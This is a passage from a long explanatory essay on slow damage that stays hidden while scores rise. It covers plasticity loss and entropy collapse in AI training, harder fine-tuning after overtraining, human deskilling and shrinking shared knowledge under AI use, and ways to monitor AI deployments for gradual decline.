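Researchers who train AI models can run experiments that would be impossible in a fishery or a school system. They can train the same model many times, save a copy at any point, and test changes on the copy while continuing to train the original. If a model's scores improve while a condition they depend on gets worse, researchers can measure the decline and test whether preventing it changes the outcome.

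### Networks that gradually stop learning

A neural network consists of simple units connected by numbers called *weights*. To train it, a program compares the network's answers with the right ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The adjustments depend on the current errors, so nothing in the standard procedure protects the network's *plasticity*, its ability to learn something different later.

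In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured this loss by training networks on a long series of small tasks. They paired off the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. A network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, it trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 new ones. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a lasting fall in accuracy had to come from changes in the network.

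Accuracy on the early tasks reached 88 percent. By the 2,000th task, it had fallen close to the level of a linear network, a much simpler design with no intermediate layers. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89 to 77 percent. Well-tuned networks typically improved over the first tasks before they declined, so a short experiment would have suggested that learning earlier tasks helps with later ones.

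In a second experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 categories of image, with five added at a time. Accuracy normally falls as categories are added, so the network's accuracy alone would not have shown whether it was learning less well. The researchers therefore compared it at each stage with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. The older network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 categories and was 5 percent less accurate by the end.

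The clearest delayed failure came from a simulated ant-like robot that earned rewards for walking forward. Although its task never changed, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. It was trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that AI companies have also used to train language models on human feedback.

In these networks, many units had become almost inactive and the weights had grown. The units' activity had also become less varied, so the network had fewer distinct patterns to build on. Dohare and colleagues designed a remedy, *continual backpropagation*, that occasionally resets the least-used units to random starting values. It scores each unit by how active it is and how strongly it connects to the next layer. A reset unit starts with no influence on the network's output, which protects existing knowledge,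 and the program won't reset it again for a while, so it has time to become useful. In the 100-category experiment, the method reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates.

That alone eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-category network. With a small additional penalty on large weights, the robot kept improving for all 50 million steps. This is better evidence of cause than any forest or refinery case can provide, because the networks with and without upkeep faced the same tasks. It doesn't show which internal change caused the damage, because the remedy affected several.

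Later work on language models makes the internal explanation less certain. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that store the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in a repeating cycle, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each language. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

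All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The effect was fairly small. Larger models benefited for longer from what they had learned in other languages. The three smallest models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages were not the only cause.

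None of the internal measures tracked the decline reliably. In one model, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-weight model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse. In another model, average weight size fell for a long stretch while the model's ability to learn was already declining.

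AI companies have mostly avoided the problem instead of solving it. They freeze a model's weights before release and usually train another model from scratch to add a lot of new information. This approach is expensive and would not help a company that wanted a model to keep learning for years. A team judged on pretraining scores may also have a reason to avoid steps that keep its models adaptable. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite work in which a stronger penalty on large weights made language models more adaptable but worsened those scores.

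### Models that stop trying alternatives

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several answers to a math or coding problem, a program checks them, and training makes the choices in the successful answers more likely. The model can learn only from answers it produces. If all eight of its attempts are the same wrong answer, none did better than the others and there is nothing to reinforce.

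The usual measure of how much a model varies its choices is *entropy*. At each token the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

summed over the possibilities. It is zero when the model is certain and higher when the probabilities are spread out. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models of up to 32 billion weights and found that average entropy dropped sharply while test scores rose. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the improvement came in the first 200. A simple formula fitted the relationship:

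R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is the test score, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and its training data. The table shows the formula for a model that always chooses between two tokens, with invented values a = 0.2 and b = 0.7.

| Probabilities of the two tokens | Entropy (H) | exp(H) | Score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 1.38 | 0.42 |
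| 99% and 1% | 0.06 | 1.06 | 0.49 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Entropy can't go below zero, so exp(H) can't go below 1. If the formula holds, the score therefore reaches its maximum of b − a, which is 0.50 here, when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for one family of models and predicted scores over the next 200 steps to within about 1 percentage point on average.

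Entropy falls because a model's likeliest choices tend to be its better ones, so rewarding success mostly makes them even likelier. Rewarding a rare choice raises entropy. Cui and colleagues therefore limited the updates for at most 2 in 1,000 tokens, chosen from those where a high probability coincided with an unusually good result. One version, Clip-Cov, excludes some of these tokens from the update, and the other, KL-Cov, penalizes large changes to their probabilities. The average score on seven math tests rose from 38.6 to about 40.5 for a model with 7 billion weights. For one with 32 billion, it rose from 45.8 to 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. verl's *Recipe* (2025) makes both methods available in a widely shared training library.

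Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is not a general law. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, kept a model's entropy near its starting level throughout training. The model's score on a hard math contest kept rising and passed that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. A model can therefore improve without using up its entropy, and the formula describes what happens when nobody intervenes to preserve it.

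Entropy is also an imperfect measure of what people want to preserve. It should fall, for example, when a model learns that 7 × 8 is 56, not 54. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a drop in average entropy can mean fewer errors, less redundant wording or the loss of useful ways to solve a problem. It uses the term "harmful collapse" only when a model's range of correct solutions narrows and the model also solves fewer problems over many attempts or does worse on unfamiliar material.

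Counting the problems a model can solve when given many attempts at each is a more direct test. Suppose that before training, a model has a 30 percent chance per attempt on each of 80 problems and no chance on 20 others. After training, it has a 90 percent chance on 60 problems and none on the other 40. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 24 to 54 out of 100. But with 64 attempts at each problem, it solves 60 problems, down from 80.

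Jin and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they updated the model more times on each batch of answers. Scores on the training problems rose, and average accuracy on new math problems improved by less than 1 percent. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell, on both math and other kinds of tests. A team that tracked only the training scores would have thought the extra updates were working and missed this decline.

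Current practice has made entropy collapse manageable but has not eliminated it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies still consistently report the collapse and that a common remedy, a direct bonus for entropy, is very sensitive to its settings. *STARE* (2026) reports that making the model's choices more random only delays the collapse. Too much randomness also harms learning, and *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that one popular fix prevented the collapse but not a later stall. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' remedies rest on a distorted estimate and may suppress tokens useful for exploration. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) takes a newer approach, planning the level of entropy over the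 whole run in advance.

In most of these runs, the score levels off without falling. The loss resembles a supporting condition running down, but it usually prevents further improvement, which is harder to notice than a breakdown.

### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Developers usually *pretrain* a language model on a huge amount of general text, then *fine-tune* this base model on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to teach it to follow instructions. Companies have kept extending pretraining because it keeps improving base models. An influential rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per weight, but Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

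Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether the gains from longer pretraining remain after fine-tuning. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights whose developers had published copies saved during pretraining. The base model improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version saved at 2.3 trillion. It was also about 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks, roughly level with a version trained on half as much text. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

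To look for a cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so beyond some point the extra damage can outweigh the gain from more pretraining. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

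As with the calculus students at the Air Force Academy, the harm appears in the next stage. The base model's scores are accurate, but a team responsible only for pretraining could meet every target and still pass on a model that is harder to use.

The number of tokens may not be the main cause. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to the weights as pretraining goes on, so the later OLMo copies differed in adjustment size as well as in tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) examined SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights whose developers had held the adjustment size constant for most of pretraining and then reduced it. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the reduction began and then rose sharply. Fine-tuning began to erase more of the model's general abilities at the same point.

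This timing is good evidence that smaller adjustments contribute, though Rofin and colleagues say they can't claim to have proved it. The number of training tokens probably matters too, because in Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments, models trained on more tokens were more fragile even though every model finished with the adjustment size at zero.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of damage this is. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat it as a loss of plasticity, the ability to learn from new training. Their formula puts the start of that loss at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights, close to where OLMo-1B got worse. Rofin and colleagues think overtrained models change too easily, so that new training overwrites old knowledge. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a model that changes too easily needs gentler fine-tuning, while one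 that can't learn may need more aggressive fine-tuning.

There are several partial fixes. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest fine-tuning adjustments that still teach the task, and suggest shortening or skipping the reduction at the end of pretraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage when fine-tuning began gradually or included some of the original pretraining text. Mixing in old text is increasingly common and may already protect many models.

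It is less clear whether the largest current models have the problem. The formula from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predicts onset at about 10 trillion tokens for a model the size of Llama-3-8B, fewer than Llama-3-8B was trained on. But this prediction extrapolates from models at most a twenty-fifth as large, and most of the direct evidence on overtraining comes from models with 3 billion weights or fewer.

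### What carries over to AI in use

These experiments show that optimizing a score can wear down a condition that later performance depends on, even when the score is accurate and there is no cheating. Inactive units, weight size and average entropy were each misleading signs of this damage in some models, as total organic matter was in the rice fields at Los Baños. Direct tests worked better, such as teaching a copy of the model a new language or giving it 64 attempts at a problem.

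AI training and hospital work run on very different time scales. A model can lose most of its entropy in 200 training steps, and a team that notices can return to a saved copy and try other settings. A hospital can't restore its staff to the skills they had before an AI tool arrived, or rerun the same two years without the tool. It also can't test a copy of its staff, so testing their unaided skill directly takes working time and may put patients at risk.

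A model with frozen weights can't lose plasticity or entropy while people use it. Any damage that builds up during deployment must therefore be elsewhere, such as in the skills of the people who rely on the model or in the new data they produce. But if the model is repeatedly updated, each update is another round of training and can cause the kinds of damage seen in these experiments.

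## Human skill and shared knowledge under AI deployment

A hospital that installs an AI tool to help doctors find growths can count how many more they find. A software company can count finished features, and a call center can count resolved calls. None of these counts measures the conditions that the results may depend on. Somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong, which takes skill that people build and maintain by doing the work themselves. Juniors have to become experts before today's experts retire. AI models learn from knowledge that people have shared publicly in writing. Developers may have to change AI-written code years after it went into use.

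Ordinary work used to replenish all four conditions as a side effect. If an AI tool takes over that work, replenishment may slow while output keeps rising. Several economic models published in 2026 describe what could follow, but they go well beyond the evidence, which is patchy and partly contradictory.

### What happens when practice declines

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker whose manager decides how much of the work to do with AI. Let u be that share, from 0 to 1, and let S be the worker's skill, which equals output when there is no AI. Output is

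output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is the work still done by hand. In the second, α is what the tool adds whoever uses it, β is how much its value depends on the user's skill, and γ reflects that people hand over the most suitable tasks first. Skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

where S̄ is the worker's full potential and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. A worker who never uses AI stays at full potential, and one who uses it for half the work drifts toward half. Practice has the same role here as upkeep in the factory.

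Suppose S̄, α, β and γ all equal 1 and κ is 0.3 a year. Output is then S + u − u². Handing the first 1 percent of the work to the tool raises output by almost 1 percent at once and eventually lowers skill by 1 percent. Because the loss arrives gradually, a manager who discounts the future at 10 percent a year counts it as three-quarters of its eventual size. The first tasks are therefore worth handing over. Later tasks suit the tool less well, so the manager stops when the tool does an eighth of the work.

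The table compares this manager with one who discounts the future at 33 percent a year, the rate Caosun and Aral use to represent someone who expects to stay about three years.

| Year | Patient manager (u = 12.5%): skill | Patient manager: output | Short-term manager (u = 26%): skill | Short-term manager: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
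| 4 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Long run | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Under the patient manager, output jumps by 10.9 percent, falls below the old level after about seven years and ends 1.6 percent below it. The manager foresees this decline but adopts the tool anyway because the early gains outweigh the later losses, making total discounted output about 1.6 percent higher than without the tool. The decline is therefore a trade-off rather than erosion, and warning the manager about it would not change the decision.

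The strength of the tool determines whether this happens. At the patient manager's discount rate, a tool with α below 0.75 is not worth adopting. If α is above 1.25, output stays higher than it was before adoption even in the long run, although skill still falls. A sensible manager adopts a tool that eventually lowers output only when α is between those values.

The short-term manager's choice leaves the worker worse off overall. Output falls below its old level after about four and a half years, by which time that manager has probably left. If the worker discounts at 10 percent, the whole stream of output is worth 0.3 percent less than it would have been without the tool. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. In this example it occurs whenever the manager's discount rate exceeds 30 percent. A worker who understood the consequences and chose freely could not end up worse off overall,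 since not using AI would always be an option.

The worker may lose out even under the patient manager, because skill can be useful outside the job, for instance in finding another employer. If those outside benefits are worth more than a sixth of what the skill produces at work, the worker would have been better off without the tool.

Tools that replace skill can also widen skill gaps between workers. When β is below 1, less skilled workers gain most from the AI, so they use it most and lose skill fastest. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers who start below about a third of their potential lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential. When β is above 1, a worker who loses skill gets less from the tool and goes back to practicing, so the process corrects itself.

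Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, derive a similar decline from a different model and show why studies could miss it. At any given skill level, more AI help makes people more productive. But it also lowers their skill, so average productivity can fall. A study that compared equally skilled people with and without the tool would find only the benefit.

Nobody has estimated the numbers in the example from data, and an eventual loss of 1.6 percent would be very hard to detect in a real company's accounts. Caosun and Aral also acknowledge that their model leaves out two effects that could improve the outcome. Workers may learn from using AI, and they may develop new skills, such as judging AI output, to replace the old ones.

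### Doctors after a period with AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centers used the tool only on certain days, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it.

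In those unassisted examinations, the detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) in the three months before the tool arrived to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

Patients in the later group were slightly younger than those in the earlier group, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and they did not know why 37 percent of the patients were examined. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a trend unrelated to AI might explain the result.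 Advanced adenomas are the more dangerous kind, and the number found per examination barely changed.

The detection rate also fell surprisingly fast for a loss of skill. It dropped by about a fifth, whereas three months of using AI half the time would reduce skill by about 4 percent at the rate of forgetting in the worked example. That rate of forgetting is only illustrative, but very experienced doctors seem unlikely to forget so quickly what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less carefully once they were used to having help. That would still harm patients, though it might be easier to reverse.

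*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. In this prospective trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

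| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from the first phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the tool was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, though the two studies' intervals overlap. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

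The trial has its own weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. The tool also gave the experienced doctors no measurable benefit, and they may have relied on it too little to lose skill.

Two smaller items also favor the reassuring view. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six doctors, reports that trainees taught with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal editorial, calls another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy a "reassuring signal".

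Caosun and Aral also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues (2026), who coined the term "intuition rust". By their account, the specialists became more productive early on while their expert judgment gradually dulled. This matches the early part of Caosun and Aral's model, in which output rises while skill declines, but not the later fall in output.

### Learners and the supply of experts

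The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. In a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. According to Aouad and colleagues, those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17 percent lower on later tests of understanding, code reading and debugging. Participants who delegated the work learned less than those who asked the AI about concepts or adapted its suggestions by hand. Aouad and colleagues say this effort preserved learning, while Caosun and Aral say the participants who made it still fell short of the group without AI.

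Studies of students suggest similar effects. Caosun and Aral cite one in which students who studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days than those who studied without it. Aouad and colleagues cite randomized trials in school and university classes in which too little hands-on practice seemed to hold back learning. They also cite trials in which AI tutoring helped, particularly where students had little access to human tutors.

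Most of this work covers hours or weeks. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) point out that early studies don't establish a lasting decline after people lose access to the AI. A much-discussed experiment on essay writing followed 54 adults through three 20-minute sessions over four months, but only 18 returned for the session in which they switched conditions.

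These trials show people learning less, not losing skills they already had. Learning less can still reduce a profession's stock of experts, because learners eventually replace those who retire. Suppose a profession has 3,000 experts, 100 retire each year, and training a replacement takes ten years. If firms halve their intake of juniors, the number of experts stays at 3,000 for ten years, then falls by 50 a year. Even if firms notice the first shortfall in year 11 and immediately restore hiring, the number will keep falling until year 21.

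Hiring of juniors seems to have dropped. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, describes two large studies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records for millions of American workers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16 percent in relative terms, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared 280,000 firms and found that those adopting generative AI sharply cut junior hiring relative to those that did not, recruiting fewer people rather than laying people off.

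Adopting firms may differ from the others in ways that also affect hiring, so AI may not explain the whole gap. The figures also measure jobs, not skills. A profession could manage with fewer juniors if each of them learned faster, and some evidence supports this. In a study of 5,000 customer service agents, an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices by 34 percent, apparently by passing on what the best agents knew. Brookings argues that this kind of work consists mainly of finding an answer that already exists, and that judgment in unfamiliar cases takes years of unaided practice. That is plausible, but nobody has yet followed AI-trained juniors long enough to test it.

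An individual firm has little reason to solve this problem, because it can hope to recruit experts that other firms have trained. If every firm in an industry does this instead of training its own, there will eventually be no experts left to recruit.

### Knowledge that people share as a by-product

A programmer who fixes a rare bug benefits mostly from the fix itself. Publishing the fix online helps many others but brings the programmer very little. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this imbalance. People in the model need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own case, such as a patient's symptoms. Effort spent on a case produces both. People make the effort only for their own case, and the general knowledge is a by-product that everyone shares.

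The stock of general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and effort renews it. If X is how precise that knowledge is, then

1/X(next period) = 1/(X + cE) + d

where E is everyone's total effort, c is how much of it turns into shared knowledge, and d is how fast the world changes. With d = 0.1 and X = 5, people must contribute 5 units of new knowledge (cE = 5) just to keep X where it is. If they contribute nothing, X drops to 3.3.

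When an AI system starts giving good advice on individual cases, people get better results at once and sensibly put in less effort. The stock of general knowledge then shrinks, which makes their own effort less useful. It also makes the AI's advice less useful, because people need general knowledge to apply it. They then put in even less effort. In the worst outcome, general knowledge disappears and the advice becomes worthless, however accurate it is.

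That collapse becomes a trap only if the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly effort responds to its reward, exceeds 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent drop in the reward for extra effort leads people to cut effort by 34 percent, compared with 10 percent at an elasticity of 1. When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a critical level, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps much of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Above that level of accuracy, general knowledge collapses in every community.

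*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) objects that nobody has measured this elasticity and that it probably differs between fields. Professional standards, curiosity and compulsory training keep people learning when they could get by without it. This is a strong objection to predictions of collapse but a weaker one to the rest of the model, because more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge when the elasticity is below 4, and beyond some level of accuracy people end up worse off in the long run.

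The basic version of the model also assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that if AI produces some new knowledge, the stock of it can fall to a low level but not to zero. They note that AI can make discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in formal proofs. A fall to zero is therefore least plausible in fields like mathematics, and more plausible where checking an answer takes years or requires real-world testing.

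They propose making AI advice deliberately less accurate. In the version they find best, a regulator withholds the advice completely until general knowledge has recovered, then permanently limits its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically unworkable and prefer improving how people pool what they learn, which always leaves people better off in the model.

The most direct evidence that people are sharing less knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Kallel and El Louadi report a study that found about a quarter fewer questions in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Activity has continued to decline since. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT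 covers well.

The comparison groups are fairly convincing evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the drop on Stack Overflow, but they don't show whether knowledge was lost. Programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats and company documents, where outsiders can't count them. The public would lose access to that knowledge, but it would still exist. AI coding tools have also kept improving while the site declined, so any shortage of new public answers has not yet noticeably held them back.

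### Code that people can still maintain

A software team delivers new features faster if its existing code is easy to understand and change. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, reviews 67 sources on AI coding tools and argues that gains for individual developers coexist with problems for the whole system. Records covering more than 10,000 developers showed 98 percent more code changes accepted and 91 percent more time spent reviewing them, with no overall improvement in delivery. Google's 2024 industry survey associated a 25 percent increase in AI adoption with a 7.2 percent drop in the stability of software releases.

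Other results in the same review are more favorable. The Google survey also found a 3.4 percent improvement in code quality. GitHub, which sells an AI coding tool, ran a randomized trial of 202 developers and found that code written with AI was slightly easier to read and maintain.

Some of the evidence concerns *churn*, the share of new lines that developers undo or rewrite within two weeks. An analysis of 153 million changed lines projected that churn would double by 2024. But churn is a poor measure of slow damage because it includes only mistakes that developers correct within those two weeks. Code that works for three years and then proves impossible to extend would not add to it. Longer review times are a visible drawback, so a company that accepts them in exchange for more code has made a trade-off.

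Most of these results also come from tools that have since been replaced. Newer coding agents can write, test, debug and reorganize code, so they could reduce the maintenance burden or add to it faster. The useful comparison would follow similar projects for several years and measure how long the same kind of change takes.

### How much of the pattern has appeared so far

AI deployment clearly meets the first part of the four-part test for erosion, because organizations that deploy AI pursue output figures. The second part, dependence on a condition that nobody tracks, holds in some places. Caosun and Aral say that organizations measure whether AI makes people faster but not whether it makes them more skilled. Colonoscopy is an exception, because Norway's national registry already records how often doctors find polyps. Researchers have also paid little attention to deskilling. In *Brainrot*,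 Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none about it.

The third part is whether pursuing output lowers the condition. The short trials are good evidence that AI help can reduce learning. The evidence that it wears down existing skill is much weaker, because the results of the Norwegian trial conflict with those of the main study that found this effect. Public question-and-answer sites have lost contributions, but it isn't clear how much knowledge was lost as a result.

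No study has found the fourth part, a long run of good results followed by a failure. Output in the worked example stays above its old level for almost seven years, so we would not expect to see a failure this soon even if the models are right. The lack of such a finding therefore can't yet show whether they are right or wrong.

### Whether lost skill will matter

People have given up many skills without much regret. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, mentions that habitual use of satellite navigation is associated with a decline in spatial memory, and most drivers seem content with that exchange. If AI keeps improving, losing the skills it displaces may not matter much either.

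The worked example partly supports this. If the tool's strength α is 1.5 instead of 1, the patient manager uses it for 37.5 percent of the work, and the worker's skill falls to 0.63. Output still ends 4.7 percent above its old level. Caosun and Aral accept that better AI could move many jobs into this range. But without the tool, the worker would now produce 37.5 percent less than before. As with fertilizer on a farm, the exchange can last if the replacement stays available and does everything the lost capacity did.

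Checking the AI's work is the hardest function to replace in this way. Brookings describes a field experiment in which consultants using AI did about 19 percentage points worse than those working without it on a task the AI could not solve, because they followed its confident wrong answers. Better models will handle many tasks that earlier ones couldn't, but somebody still has to recognize the tasks they can't handle. Aouad and colleagues show that improvement can make this problem worse. If an AI gives better answers when it works but fails just as often, people put in less effort, and the extra damage from the failures can exceed the gain from the better answers.

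Lost skill also makes it harder to stop relying on AI. In Lambiotte's model, people copy colleagues who are doing better, and their skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. If an expert's work is worth 1, a population of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Under the model's usual settings, once everyone relies on AI and has lost the skill, the value of AI-assisted work must fall below about 0.32 before people return to working without it. Anyone who tries to return earlier starts as a beginner and earns less than the colleagues who stayed with AI. A few years of unusually cheap AI could therefore leave a profession dependent on it after prices rise.

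This result assumes that people consider only their present earnings, not the skill they could regain. A profession that required regular unaided practice, or paid people while they retrained, would find it easier to return. In the model, the point of return depends on how quickly people relearn the skill, not on how quickly they lost it. Caosun and Aral's example implies that relearning half of a lost skill takes 2.3 years, but this figure is also an assumption.

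Organizations can also choose tools and routines that keep people practicing. Caosun and Aral suggest, for example, that junior lawyers write their own analysis before seeing the AI's version, and that a diagnostic tool show its reasoning so doctors can check it. The same tool can do less harm to learning when people question it and adapt its suggestions, as some of the programmers did. These methods usually slow the work at first, so a manager with a target to meet this quarter has a reason to avoid them.

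## Monitoring AI deployments for slow damage

In the worked example of skill loss, a worker's output stays above its old level for almost seven years after an AI tool arrives. AI models don't stay in use that long. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate, the worker would use about 35 versions before output fell below its old level, and the version that started the decline would have been replaced years earlier.

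Testing each version before release can't catch this kind of damage, because every version may be better than the last while the people who use them lose skill. Detecting it requires tracking the users, their organizations and the public information that people and models both draw on, since these stay in place as the versions change. This tracking will seldom reveal which version did the damage, but that is acceptable for a hospital, which mainly needs to know whether its doctors could still manage if the tool failed.

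The model also needs monitoring, because some failures result from a single update. Some of that monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and that reasoning is becoming less informative.

### Alarms that adjust to a decline

Much monitoring of deployed AI looks for sudden faults. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) describes a program that compares each reading with a moving average of recent ones and raises an alarm when the gap is unusually large. In simulations, the program detected an AI agent drifting from its goal after 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits.

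Comparing a score with its moving average is a poor way to detect slow decline because the average falls too. In Shukla's default settings, the newest reading gets a quarter of the weight, so during a steady fall the average lags by only three readings' worth of change. Suppose a weekly skill score falls by 0.01 standard deviations every week. After four years it is about 2 standard deviations lower, but it has never been more than 0.03 below its moving average. To detect the decline, the organization would have to compare the score with a fixed baseline from before it adopted the tool.

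Even when someone records the right figures, the people who run the system may not see them. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a ranking system whose click rate rose while user trust and retention gradually fell. Nobody noticed the decline for several weeks because other teams held the long-term figures and rarely sampled them. Pandey doesn't name the system, so outsiders can't check the account.

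### Tests without the tool

The most direct way to check people's skill is to take the tool away for a while and see how they do. Airlines have long had to guard against skill loss, since autopilots do most of the flying on a normal flight. Pilots must regularly show in a simulator that they can still fly by hand, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have them practice hand flying on ordinary flights when conditions allow.

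A test can be misleadingly reassuring if it covers only some of the skills that may have faded. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft had mostly held up, even when they rarely practiced it, but they had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A test of hand-flying alone would have missed this.

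The equivalent skill for someone who works with AI is noticing when the AI is wrong. An employer could test this by planting known errors in the AI's answers to old cases and counting how many the staff catch. Using old cases doesn't put current patients or customers at risk. The employer should draw the cases at random from a large collection so that staff can't prepare for particular ones. Teachers had prepared students for particular test questions before audit tests exposed the inflated scores.

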